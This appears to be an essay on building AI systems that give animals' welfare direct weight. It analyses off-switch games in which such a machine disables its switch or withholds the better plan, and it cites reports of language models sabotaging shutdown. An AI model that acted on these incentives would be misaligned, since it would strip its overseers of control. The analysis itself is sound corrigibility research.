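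The estimate may go wrong if the animal is still learning and doesn't yet act efficiently. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) proves that some methods can recover the preferences of a learner who improves over time, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. A hen moved from a cage to an aviary is still learning. She may ignore the perches at first because she has never used one, and a machine that assumed she knew what she was doing would conclude that she didn't want them.

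Russell reports in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a machine with no knowledge of a person's preferences will take "empowering" actions, which widen the range of things the person can do. A machine that knows very little about a hen could likewise give her more choices, perhaps by opening a door.

An animal beneficiary lacks a way to correct the machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that a machine gains nothing by waiting for someone whose decision is unrelated to whether the action is good. If a hen treads on an off-switch by accident, the machine learns nothing from it. A machine can defer to a hen by opening a door and letting her choose whether to go through, but few decisions about her life can be reduced to such a choice. The same paper describes a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving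 the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible, since the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. Nobody concludes from this that the toddler's interests shouldn't count. Toddlers have parents who can speak for them, which suggests another design, in which a human speaks for the animal.

### A guardian for the hen

A human guardian could play on the hen's behalf. The machine would give the guardian's account of the hen's welfare a weight of m and respond to her objections. Being human, the guardian can do everything in the table above that the hen can't. For example, she can read a plan for a new shed, explain what is wrong with it and ask the machine to stop.

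The guardian can also misreport. Suppose the machine gives the hen a direct weight of 0.3 and relies on the guardian to report how much a cage would hurt the hen, where the true figure is 1. If a guardian who sells eggs reports anything below one-third, the machine builds the cage. A guardian devoted to hens might exaggerate the harm and block a cage whose savings outweighed it.

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose for dishonesty fails when a guardian reports a hen's preferences. It works because people who lie about their own preferences have to live with the results of acting on the lie, but when a guardian lies, the hen lives with those results instead. Designers could give guardians a reason to be honest by paying them according to how the hens fare afterwards, provided somebody other than the guardian measures it.

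Another option is to appoint several guardians and use the median of their reports. Suppose five guardians put the harm of a cage at 0.2, 0.8, 1, 1.1 and 3. The median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the last guardian reports 30 instead, whereas the average jumps from 1.22 to 6.62. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because the guardians choose a single number and each presumably prefers results closer to her own view. Using the median doesn't help if three of the five guardians sell eggs, so it matters a lot who appoints them. If the village majority does, the hen's direct weight could be controlled by the people it was meant to protect her from.

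The beneficiary and guardian designs work better together. The machine can check the guardian's reports against the hens' behaviour, and the guardian can catch mistakes in what the machine infers from that behaviour. In both designs, though, the machine's objective includes something that the people who can switch it off may not care about.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the off-switch as a one-round game. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to a person, and only she knows U. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the machine off. Being off is worth 0.

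If she is rational, she allows the action when U is above 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting then secures every good outcome and avoids every bad one, so it is never worse for the machine than acting at once or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. The incentive to wait grows with the machine's uncertainty about U and shrinks as she becomes more prone to mistakes. A machine that was certain of U but uncertain whether she would choose correctly would have reason to bypass her.

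If the action is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1 to her, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.5, because she allows the action half the time and gains 1 when she does.

Now suppose the action would also give some animals a benefit of 4. If the machine gives them no weight and she doesn't care about them, nothing changes. If the machine gives them a direct weight of 0.5, the benefit adds 2 to the action's value, raising it to 3 or 1. Acting at once is then worth 2, but waiting is worth only 1.5, because she still stops the action half the time and the machine loses an outcome it values at 1. The machine therefore does better by disabling the switch.

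The conflict disappears if she gives the animals the same weight as the machine does. She then also values the action at 3 or 1, so she always allows it, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting. Giving animals direct weight therefore damages deference only when the machine's weight differs from hers.

The size of that difference matters too. Let p be the probability that she would stop the action, L the average loss to her if it went ahead in those cases, and G the benefit to the animals. Compared with acting at once, the machine gains

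p × (L − mG)

by waiting. In the example this is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. If the action were instead worth +3 or −3 to her, it would be 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5, and the machine would wait even though she cared nothing for the animals.

A machine that gives animals direct weight therefore still defers to people when they stand to lose more from a mistake than the animals stand to gain, after weighting. This is somewhat reassuring when human lives are at stake and few animals are affected. It is much less reassuring for farming, where even a tiny m is multiplied by the welfare of billions of animals and people may feel strongly that the decision is theirs.

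Making the machine unsure about the animals as well does not keep it deferential if the person is indifferent to them. If the benefit of 4 is replaced with an equal chance of 0 or 8, waiting is still worth 1.5 and acting 2, because her decision carries no information about whether the benefit is 0 or 8. The machine would learn more by watching the animals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related weakness of their model, which treats the person as the only source of information about the objective. If another source were available, a machine might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

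The result is different when the action harms animals. Suppose the action is worth +1 or −1 to the person and harms the animals by 4. If the machine gives the animals' interests a weight of 0.5, it values the action at −1 or −3. Waiting for the person's decision is worth −0.5, because she would allow the action half the time, so the machine does better by switching itself off, which is worth 0. Here too the machine stops deferring to her, but it does so by shutting down instead of helping, which is far less dangerous than resisting shutdown.

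Research on assistance games has also identified this weak point. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which a machine in such a game will shut down as it should. One is that the human never asks for shutdown when carrying on would be better. A machine that gives animals direct weight will count a person indifferent to them as breaking this condition whenever she stops something that helps animals more than it harms her.

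Even when a machine and a person agree on how much weight the animals get, the machine may not always do best to defer. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a machine may do better by not waiting for a rational person with an identical payoff, if each has information the other lacks. In the paper's example, only the person can see which operating system her computer runs, and only the machine can see which system some file-deleting code was written for. Always asking her before running the code has an average payoff of 1. Running the less risky kind of code without asking, and asking about the other kind, has an average payoff of 1.75. A machine that monitors ten thousand hens will have a great deal of information that the farmer lacks. If it can tell her everything it has seen, she can safely make the decision. If it can tell her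 only some of it, Garber and colleagues find that communicating can even make it defer less.

### Ways to keep the switch

Designers who want both direct concern for animals and human control have at least three options. They can make deference a fixed rule that outranks the payoff, turn concern for animals into a limit on the machine's own conduct, or have the machine treat human judgement as evidence about how much animals should count. The table gives the average results for the person and the animals in the two examples above, where an action worth +1 or −1 to an indifferent person either benefits animals by 4 or harms them by 4.

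| Design | Action that helps animals | Action that harms animals |
|---|---|---|
| No direct weight | Waits: person 0.5, animals 2 | Waits: person 0.5, animals −2 |
| Weight of 0.5, no safeguard | Acts at once: person 0, animals 4 | Declines: person 0, animals 0 |
| Weight of 0.5, fixed rule of waiting | Waits: person 0.5, animals 2 | Waits: person 0.5, animals −2 |
| No weight, limit on harm | Waits: person 0.5, animals 2 | Declines: person 0, animals 0 |
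| Uncertain weight, trust in the person | Waits: person 0.5, animals 2 | Waits: person 0.5, animals −2 |

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) studies machines whose payoff function differs from the human's because of a programming error. A machine that gives animals' interests direct weight differs by design from a human who is indifferent to them, but the control problem is the same. In the paper's example, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5, while the machine can gain at most 2. Adding an off-switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine ignores it. Hard-wiring the machine to obey the switch raises the human's expected payoff to 0.9. But if the machine can find a route that avoids the places where the switch works, it takes that route and the loss returns, because the hard-wired rule stops it from disobeying an order without removing its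 reason to avoid receiving one.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits a machine's objective into five parts and ranks them. Deference comes first, then keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, with the ordinary task last. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure in a higher-ranked part. Nayebi proves that such a machine always waits for approval in a version of the off-switch game, and that the chance of failure stays small when the machine has learned each part with small errors. Benavoli and colleagues reach a similar design by making an order to shut down infinitely more important than the task.

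Nayebi's proof would still hold if the task payoff included animals' welfare, as long as that payoff has an upper limit. Including billions of hens would require either a very high limit or a cap on how much the hens could count. The penalty for irreversible effects counts changes an action makes in either direction, so if designers listed hens' welfare among the things to preserve, the machine would be penalized as much for improving it as for harming it. The machine's options are also ranked so that switching itself off is no better than acting without permission. In the one-round game, where only one action is available, the machine must therefore propose that action even if it hurts animals, and let the person decide.

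Under a fixed rule, direct weight would make a difference in a richer game where the machine chooses which plans to propose, even though it appears to make none in the table. Suppose one shed design is worth 1 to the farmer, while another is worth 0.9 to her and gives the hens a benefit of 1. With a weight of 0.5 on the hens' benefit, the machine proposes the second. She approves it because it is better than nothing, so the hens are better off and she gets 0.1 less than she would have from the first. The off-switch protects her only from plans that are worse than nothing, so a machine could get her to approve a second-best plan by never mentioning the best one. She would be entitled to hear about both designs, and might then choose the first.

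Nayebi also proves that obedience and benefit are independent, so a machine can accept every correction and still leave people worse off. To guarantee that people benefit, he assumes, among other things, a vigilant overseer who stops the machine whenever stopping would be better for her. An overseer who doesn't care about hens won't stop the machine for their sake, so the guarantee doesn't extend to them.

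Both designs specify a machine's objective exactly, which developers of language models can't yet do. Benavoli and colleagues cite tests in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over other instructions.

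Under a **limit on conduct**, the machine's objective contains only human preferences, but the machine won't propose or carry out an action that harms animals beyond some threshold. *AI Alignment*, a paper by Singer, Tse, Ziesche and Moret, defends a principle that could supply this threshold: people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice.

The wording of the limit determines whether it gives the machine a reason to resist being switched off. A rule against harming hens gives it no such reason, because a machine that is off complies perfectly. But a rule that the machine must keep hens from harm restores the incentive to resist, because the machine can't protect them once it is off.

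This is the only safeguard in the table that does better for animals than giving them no weight at all, but it only prevents harm. The machine won't build the cage, but it has no reason to open an existing one or to install the free perch that nobody minds either way. The villagers can also build the cage themselves or buy a machine without the limit. They do lose some obedience, because the machine will refuse some of their orders, though they can still switch it off.

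In this design the machine doesn't know how much animals ought to count, and it treats people's decisions as evidence about the answer. Suppose the right weight is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the machine is considering the action that helps animals. Acting at once is worth 2. Waiting for the person to decide is worth 2.25 if she knows the right weight and decides by it, but 1.5 if she ignores animals whatever the right weight is. The machine will therefore wait only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that she is judging by the right weight. The threshold is the same in the example where the action harms animals.

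That makes the machine's obedience depend on its estimate of how reliable human moral judgment is. People who profit from caging hens may not be two-thirds reliable in their judgments about hens, and a machine that had read Singer and Tse might estimate a lower figure. Designers can remove the risk by defining the right weight as whatever people decide, but the hens then depend on human concern again.

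Anima International would rely less on human judgement. In a post, it proposes fixing a few broad principles now, such as compassion for any being that can suffer, and leaving the harder quantitative questions to future AI systems that reason better than people do. Ideally, it suggests, developers would give an AI a degree of confidence in each moral claim, such as 98 per cent that animals should be treated as sentient and 10 per cent that hens in battery cages have lives worth living. An assistance game could represent these numbers directly as a prior, but Anima International doubts that current training methods can instil them in a language model nearly that precisely. It also expects AI systems to end up making these decisions without people, which would leave no human judgement for them to defer to.

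## Finding out what animals want

A machine that gives direct weight to hens' welfare needs evidence of what is good for them. Unlike a householder, a hen can't tell the machine what she wants, so it must rely on her behavior and physiology.

### Ziesche on value extraction

In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche treats finding out what animals want as a problem of value extraction, which means identifying a being's values precisely enough for an AI system to act on them. Ziesche would build on animal welfare science, which uses behavioural indicators, such as where an animal goes, what it tries to get or avoid, and sometimes its facial expression, and physiological ones, such as body temperature and the activity of the hormonal system that responds to stress. An injected microchip can record both movement and temperature, although catching a wild animal to tag it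 can be stressful for the animal. Camera traps and satellites can monitor wild animals from a distance.

Ziesche mainly proposes giving AI systems raw data instead of people's conclusions about it. People who want meat, eggs or land have a motive to conclude that animals are doing well, and a machine might find patterns that nobody has noticed. The precaution seems worth taking, but it doesn't remove human interests from the data. A farmer chooses which sensors to install, and may pay for ones that count eggs but not for ones that detect frustration. Raw data also lacks labels, so a machine might discover that some hens move little and have low stress hormone levels, but still be unable to tell whether they are content or have given up.

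Ziesche matches the possible evidence to the targets for alignment that Gabriel listed.

| Target | What the AI would go by | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed intentions | The animal's own reports | Nobody can yet take such reports |
| Revealed preferences | Behavioural indicators | Animals sometimes choose things that harm them |
| Informed preferences | What the animal would want in the long run | The AI has to override choices it has observed |
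| Interest or well-being | Physiological indicators, ideally the brain processes that accompany well-being | Most present measures are indirect |

He would instruct the AI to conserve endangered species without first extracting their preferences, because he assumes that every animal species, conscious or not, prefers to preserve itself. This is a mistake, because a tiger may want to stay alive without wanting there to be more tigers. Conservation may be a good goal, but it would come from people rather than from the animals.

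### Choosing and paying

The simplest way to find out what a hen prefers is to give her a choice. Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, let hens move freely between a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and they showed no preference. Given a choice between a battery cage and an outside run, they clearly preferred the run, though previous experience strongly affected the choice. Hens from battery cages preferred the run only once they had got used to it, while hens that had been living outside preferred it consistently.

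A machine that saw only the first result might conclude that hens don't mind cages. Dawkins suggested that the hens may not have found the pen very different from the cage, since it was also indoors and differed mainly in its size and its floor of wood shavings. A follow-up experiment, *Welfare and the structure of a battery cage* (Dawkins, 1978), supports the idea that people had been varying the wrong thing. Hens preferred a large cage to a small one and a floor of grass to one of wire, but they chose a small cage with grass over a large cage with wire.

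Choice tests rank the options but don't show how much the animal values each one, as *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* points out. Demand tests try to measure this by making the animal work for what it gets. Dawkins (1990), in *From an animal's point of view*, argued that how hard an animal will work to reach or escape a situation is an index of how it feels about it. If an animal keeps working for something as the effort required rises, which economists call inelastic demand, withholding it is very likely to make the animal suffer.

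Cooper and Appleby (2003), in *The Value of Environmental Resources to Domestic Hens*, trained twelve hens to push at a locked door until a sensor had recorded enough work to open it. The door led sometimes to an enclosed nest box and sometimes back to a home pen with food, water, litter and a perch. Forty minutes before laying an egg, the hens worked about as hard for the nest as for the home pen after four hours without food. Twenty minutes before laying, they worked even harder for the nest. What a hen wants most can therefore change within an hour, and a machine that estimated one fixed θ for her would miss that change.

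In a more recent test, nine hens had to push through a weighted door. Cartoni Mancinelli, Chiattelli and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the motivation of laying hens to outdoor space access*, started the door at 150 grams and added 100 grams every two days. No hen reached the feed once the door weighed 650 grams, but some pushed up to 750 grams to get outdoors. The average maximum was 445 grams, more than a quarter of a hen's body weight, and it didn't differ between feed and outdoor space. The researchers also calculated the elasticity of demand,

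−(proportional change in visits) ÷ (proportional change in weight)

so if a door became 10 per cent heavier and visits fell by 5 per cent, the elasticity would be 0.5. Demand was less elastic for outdoor space than for feed.

The results suggest that the hens, when they could eat freely, worked about as hard to get outdoors as they had worked for more food when they were only partly fed. That is not enough to conclude that hens value the outdoors more than food. The hens received 90 grams of feed each evening during the feed test, so they were not starving, and they did the outdoor test second, when they had more practice with heavy doors. There were also only nine hens, all in one pen.

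In *Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate*, ten cows pushed about as much weight to reach a mechanical brush as to reach fresh feed. They pushed less to reach an empty space, which served as a control, so they weren't pushing just to see what was on the other side.

These tests resemble the remedy that Fickinger and colleagues proposed for dishonest principals, which was to make people do real work before the machine acts on their preferences. A hen likewise reveals her preference through effort when she pushes on a heavy door. However, *Operant animal welfare* describes "extensive and vigorous debate" about whether researchers are correctly applying the economic analogy between work and payment.

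### Is the best option any good?

Neither kind of test shows whether the option a hen prefers is good for her or only less bad. In the noisy-choice model, adding the same constant to every utility multiplies every exp(β × utility) by the same factor, which cancels out and leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If litter is worth 1 to a hen and wire is worth −1, she chooses litter about 88 per cent of the time when β is 1. If litter is worth −9 and wire −11, she chooses it just as often. A machine could not work out which hen it was looking after from choices between the two, however many it observed.

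Tests of mood and pain get closer to an answer. People in low spirits tend to expect the worst from ambiguous events, and judgement-bias tests check animals for the same tendency. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard one tone, and to leave it alone when they heard another to avoid a burst of noise. They then played tones between the two. Rats living in unpredictable housing were slower to press after tones close to the food tone, as if they expected a worse outcome. But the test only compares groups, so it can show that a change in housing has lowered rats' mood without showing whether either group's mood is good.

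Facial pain scales have a more natural zero, because an animal can be free of pain. Dale Langford, Jeffrey Mogil and colleagues published one for mice in 2010. Observers score each of five features, such as narrowed eyes and ear position, from 0 to 2. The scores rose after procedures that cause pain lasting minutes or hours, and a painkiller lowered them. A camera system could apply such a scale in a shed all day, which suits Ziesche's proposal well, but a hen whose face shows no pain may still be bored or frustrated.

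### Recovering objectives from movement

Each welfare test covers one resource or feeling. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer whatever an animal seems to be pursuing from its ordinary movements.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied it to the roundworm *C. elegans*. They raised worms at 20°C, some with food and some without, then put 80 to 150 at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour. They described a worm's state by the temperature around it and how fast that temperature was changing. The probability of a move from state s to state s′ was

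π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) × exp(v(s′))

where P(s′ | s) is the probability that the worm would drift from s to s′ without steering, and v(s′) is the value of being in s′. The method looks for the v that makes the recorded movements most probable.

For fed worms, v was highest at a steady 20°C. For starved worms, v was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures. Worms simulated with the values recovered from fed worms gathered around 20°C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25°C. The model predicted the real worms' movements better when it included the change in temperature as well as the temperature.

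A machine that acted on these results to help the worms could easily go wrong. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that fed worms head for 20°C because they associate it with food, so a machine that held the plate at 20°C might be giving them a sign of food without any food. The researchers also destroyed one type of temperature-sensing neuron in some worms, and the recovered values then rose steadily as the temperature fell. Those worms may have come to prefer the cold, or they may have lost the sense they needed to find 20°C, but the method represents either possibility as a change in v.

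There is less data on seabirds. In *Improved Activity Forecasting for Generating Trajectories*, Ogawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2019) used 43 flight tracks to estimate how rewarding each place on a map seemed to be, and used this to fill gaps in ten other tracks. Filling the gaps with straight lines gave an average error of 12.20 on their measure of the distance between two paths. Their best version reduced this to 5.13, compared with 5.33 for an earlier, much slower method. This is useful to ecologists whose trackers fail, but it explains little about why the birds go where they do.

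A more ambitious study, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026), used records of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours in a dark maze with 127 locations, one of which gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The model allows a mouse to switch goals. The researchers set the number of goals at three and named the ones the model found "getting water", "going home" and "exploring". On data kept back from training, the model scored −0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and an earlier method scored −0.73. If these are averages per move, the new model gave the mouse's actual next move a probability of about 52 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the earlier method.

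*MA-UITD* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes five pairs of mice that earned a reward when both went to the same zone. In each pair, one mouse led and the other followed. The researchers inferred a separate objective for each mouse, considering only objectives based on positions and distance. In the inferred objectives, leaders mostly valued particular places, and followers valued being close to their partner. Followers may have sought closeness only as a means to the reward, since the task rewarded them for being where the leader was. A machine could therefore wrongly conclude that they like company.

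They also warn that more than one reward can explain such data, and that the data contain little evidence about situations the animals never entered. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is about people, also notes that many different rewards can produce the same behaviour. With people, though, a machine can ask questions to narrow the possibilities.

### Asking the animal

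Ziesche hopes that AI will eventually allow animals to report their own interests, and there has been some progress on decoding their calls. In 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on recordings of wild Atlantic spotted dolphins. It predicts the next sound in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word, but this doesn't require knowing what the sounds mean. In the same year Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend studied meaning more directly. They noted hundreds of details about the circumstances of each of 700 recorded bonobo calls, and found that bonobos combine calls in ways that affect their meaning.

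The meanings given to calls in the bonobo study came from what the animals and their companions were doing at the time. Decoded calls therefore depend on behavioural evidence, and misreading what a bonobo was trying to do would lead to a mistranslation. A reliable dictionary would still help a machine a great deal if it included calls for pain or fear. It is less likely to include preferences about future conditions, such as how next year's sheds should be built.

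### From what an animal pursues to what is good for it

A machine that correctly inferred everything a hen pursues could still be wrong about her welfare, because animals can want things that they don't enjoy. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still lick their lips at the taste of sugar. Inverse reinforcement learning recovers what drives behaviour, which is closer to wanting than to liking. In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the average rewards inferred from 159 sequences of free behaviour in mice had a correlation of around 0.3 with the dopamine recorded in their brains. This is a rare check of inferred rewards against something other than behaviour, but the correlation accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation, and dopamine isn't a measure of pleasure.

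Evolution is one reason for the gap. Ziesche quotes the observation that it "optimizes for reproductive success rather than individual wellbeing". A male that fights rivals until he is badly injured may leave more offspring, and a machine that inferred his objective would help him get into more fights. Dawkins's account of suffering offers a partial reply. If suffering evolved to keep animals away from threats to their fitness, then being unable to do what they are strongly motivated to do should usually feel bad, whatever the motivation evolved for. For example, a nest box does nothing for a hen's reproduction if a farmer takes the egg, but being shut out of it may still distress her.

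The reply is weaker for animals that people have bred for profit. Farmers restrict the feed of broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens, because birds bred to grow so fast become obese and unhealthy if they eat freely. *Measuring Motivation for Appetitive Behaviour* reports experiments in which restricted birds were 3.6 times as motivated to get food as birds that were usually fed freely but had gone 72 hours without food. The figure may be too high, because the birds had to peck a key for food and hungry birds peck more anyway. But a machine that served these birds would have to either leave them hungry or let them eat until they became ill, and the fault lies in how people bred them.

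Animals with ordinary appetites also make choices that harm them. Ziesche mentions animals that eat unhealthy food or lick and scratch their wounds, and pigeons that choose badly when outcomes depend on chance. He suggests that an AI could work out an animal's long-term values and override its less wise choices, as a vet does by fitting a dog with a cone. However, the AI could also dismiss any behaviour that contradicted its account of what an animal wants. If a hen kept pushing at the door to the run, the AI could infer that she would prefer the barn if she understood parasites, and nothing she did afterwards would count as evidence against that inference.

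Captivity also shapes preferences. Dawkins's caged hens did not choose the run at first, but hens from cages and hens from outdoors both ended up preferring it. When animals with opposite histories develop the same preference, their histories are a poor explanation for it. A machine could look for such shared preferences by giving animals time with each option before relying on their choices.

Experience can't solve the problem for whole lives. Russell defines preferences as rankings of complete futures, which a hen never compares. She may choose the outdoor run at noon without having weighed a life with a run and foxes against a longer life in a barn. A machine would have to infer her ranking of lives from her choices between moments, and someone would have to decide how to combine the moments.

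People have all these faults to some degree.

| Fault | The same fault in people | How animals differ |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that serve reproduction | Jealousy and the pursuit of status can make people miserable | Mostly in degree, though breeders have deliberately altered farm animals' drives |
| Harmful short-term choices | Smoking and gambling | In kind: a smoker can ask for help to stop and can judge the help afterwards |
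| Preferences shaped by conditions | People who have had little learn to want less | In degree: wider experience can help both |
| Futures never experienced | Nobody knows how they will like a fruit they have never tasted | In kind: a person can learn about an option from a description |

Both differences in kind arise because animals lack language. Infants lack it too, but most grow up and can then say what their parents got wrong. Hens can never review the judgements that a human guardian or a machine makes for them.

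### Which animals can feel anything

An animal that feels nothing has no welfare to serve, even if its objective is clear. Yamaguchi and colleagues write that their method identified which states are "pleasant and unpleasant" for a worm with about 300 neurons. But the method would work just as well on a thermostat, which, like the worm, steers towards a temperature, so recovering an objective is no evidence of sentience.

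Ziesche would include every sentient species and suggests that advanced AI might identify them from large amounts of data, perhaps with the help of direct communication. It is hard to see how data alone would be enough, because we have no way to check whether an animal such as a shrimp feels pain. People can train a machine to recognize tumours only because doctors can confirm which patients have them.

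Researchers look for behaviour that would be hard to explain without feeling. In 2021 Jonathan Birch and colleagues at the London School of Economics applied eight criteria to cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) and decapods (crabs and their relatives). The criteria included whether the animal trades off a threat against a reward, and whether it values a painkiller when it is injured. They found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. The British government extended its animal sentience law to both groups. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers launched the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which claims strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, but only a realistic possibility of it in other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

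A machine could represent this doubt as a probability and update it. Suppose it gives a species of crab a 0.2 chance of being sentient, then sees one tend a wound. If 90 per cent of sentient species and 30 per cent of non-sentient ones would do this, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43. If the crab had only moved towards warmer water, which both kinds might do equally often, the chance would stay at 0.2. The 30 per cent is a guess, and researchers can't measure it because they have no collection of animals known to be non-sentient.

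## Weighing animals' interests against human ones and each other

A machine that knew exactly what every person and animal stood to gain or lose would still need a rule for deciding whose interests take priority when they conflict. In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche calls this the problem of value aggregation. The most common rule is a weighted sum.

### The weighted sum

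The machine represents how well things go for each individual i by a utility uᵢ, gives that individual a weight aᵢ, and chooses the action with the highest expected value of

a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, gives a reason to add utilities instead of, say, multiplying them. It assumes, as described earlier, that the machine is indifferent whenever every member of the population is. It also assumes that the members' and the machine's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory.

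The indifference assumption means that the machine's valuation can depend only on the members' utilities. The axioms mean that a half chance of an outcome contributes half of that outcome's value, both for each member and for the machine. The machine's valuation must therefore be linear in the members' utilities, so it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

Animals may not satisfy these axioms. Hens don't compare complete futures or lotteries among them, and pigeons choose poorly between gambles. Designers could replace a hen's preferences with a measure of her welfare, but the measure would need a scale on which differences have definite sizes. Many welfare assessments only grade animals from A to E, and these grades can't be added because they give an order but not the distance between grades.

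The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, which is a more serious difficulty. Doubling all of a hen's utilities and halving her weight leaves the machine's choices unchanged, so the weights mean nothing until someone puts her utilities and a person's on a common scale. For humans, Harsanyi proposed imagining oneself in another person's position, with that person's tastes. Someone trying to imagine a hen's position and tastes has much less evidence to work from.

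In *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, Dusel and Wieck (2025) reviewed 73 publications, many of them by economists who want to include animals in these calculations. Designers can account for a difference between species in the measure of welfare or in the weight they give it, but if they do both, they may discount animals twice. Suppose the gap between a hen's best and worst feelings is a third of the gap for a person. If designers record this in her utilities and also give her a weight of one-third because she feels less, she counts for a ninth as much as a person.

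Designers could instead measure each animal against the best and worst that its own kind can experience. Dusel and Wieck warn that this can hide problems people have bred into animals. If the scale for dairy cows comes from today's high-yielding breeds, a cow in poor condition may look fairly well off, and breeding healthier cows will seem less urgent.

### Published weights

In 2021 and 2022, the research organization Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species and compared them with that of humans. A species' welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states a member can be in at any one time. The organization assumed that welfare consists of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. On these assumptions, a species' welfare range relative to the human one can serve as its weight.

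Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers started from theories of what feelings are for, such as learning or comparing options, and listed about a hundred traits that might indicate stronger feelings. They searched the scientific literature for each trait in each species, scored the results with several models, and combined the models by repeated random sampling. They then adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more in a second than people do, as their ability to see faster flickering might suggest, and for the chance that a species isn't sentient at all.

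| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The median for chickens compares the intensity of feelings at a single moment, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. The value of a decision also depends on how much it changes each animal's welfare within its range and for how long. In an illustration from Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is halfway to the worst state she could be in, and a cage-free hen is a quarter of the way there. With a weight of 0.332, keeping one hen out of a cage for a year would be worth 0.083 years of healthy human life, so doing the same for twelve hens would be worth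 about one year.

Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, argues for very low confidence in these figures. Researchers have barely studied some species, so a low score may only reflect missing data. The main model treats each trait as either present or absent, so it scores shrimp and bonobos as equally social. A much longer list of traits would probably favour more complex animals. Some traits may not indicate stronger feelings. For instance, anxiety could displace an animal's other feelings instead of adding to them.

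Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, replied to Brobin that he agreed with all these limitations. He pointed out that better data would probably raise the estimates for fish and flies, while grading traits by degree would lower others. He also thought the alternatives deserved low confidence. In *New Open Access Book*, he stands by a looser conclusion, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than the worst human pain. This is easier to defend than any number in the table. Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but left the result alone because it knew of no principled way to correct it.

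Dusel and Wieck also report the criticism that the method may penalize animals for lacking abilities they have no use for. A solitary animal doesn't suffer from the absence of romantic love, and a dog might regard the human sense of smell as a serious deficiency. Dusel and Wieck also list rival weights for chickens based on neuron counts. Two are close to 0.0035 and the lowest is about 0.000003, so the highest published median is more than 100,000 times the lowest weight. Neuron counts are a crude measure, since many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling.

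None of these weights quite suits an assistance game, which is supposed to satisfy preferences. The philosopher Tatjana Visak argues that having one's preferences satisfied means the same thing for every species. On that view, all species have an equal capacity for welfare, and a hen's weight would be 1. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, expects other theories of welfare to lower its estimates by about two-thirds at most. A reduction of that size would give chickens a weight of about 0.11, just above the 0.1 that the hen in the village needed to stay out of her cage.

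### When animals outnumber people

About 8.3 billion people and 27 billion farmed chickens are alive at any one time. The table multiplies the number of chickens by three of the weights above, where each person has a weight of 1.

| Weight of one chicken | Source of the weight | Chickens' total, in human equivalents | Chickens' share of the combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0035 | Neuron count | 0.09 billion | 1% |
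| 0.11 | Median reduced by two-thirds | 3.0 billion | 26% |
| 0.332 | Median for chickens | 9.0 billion | 52% |

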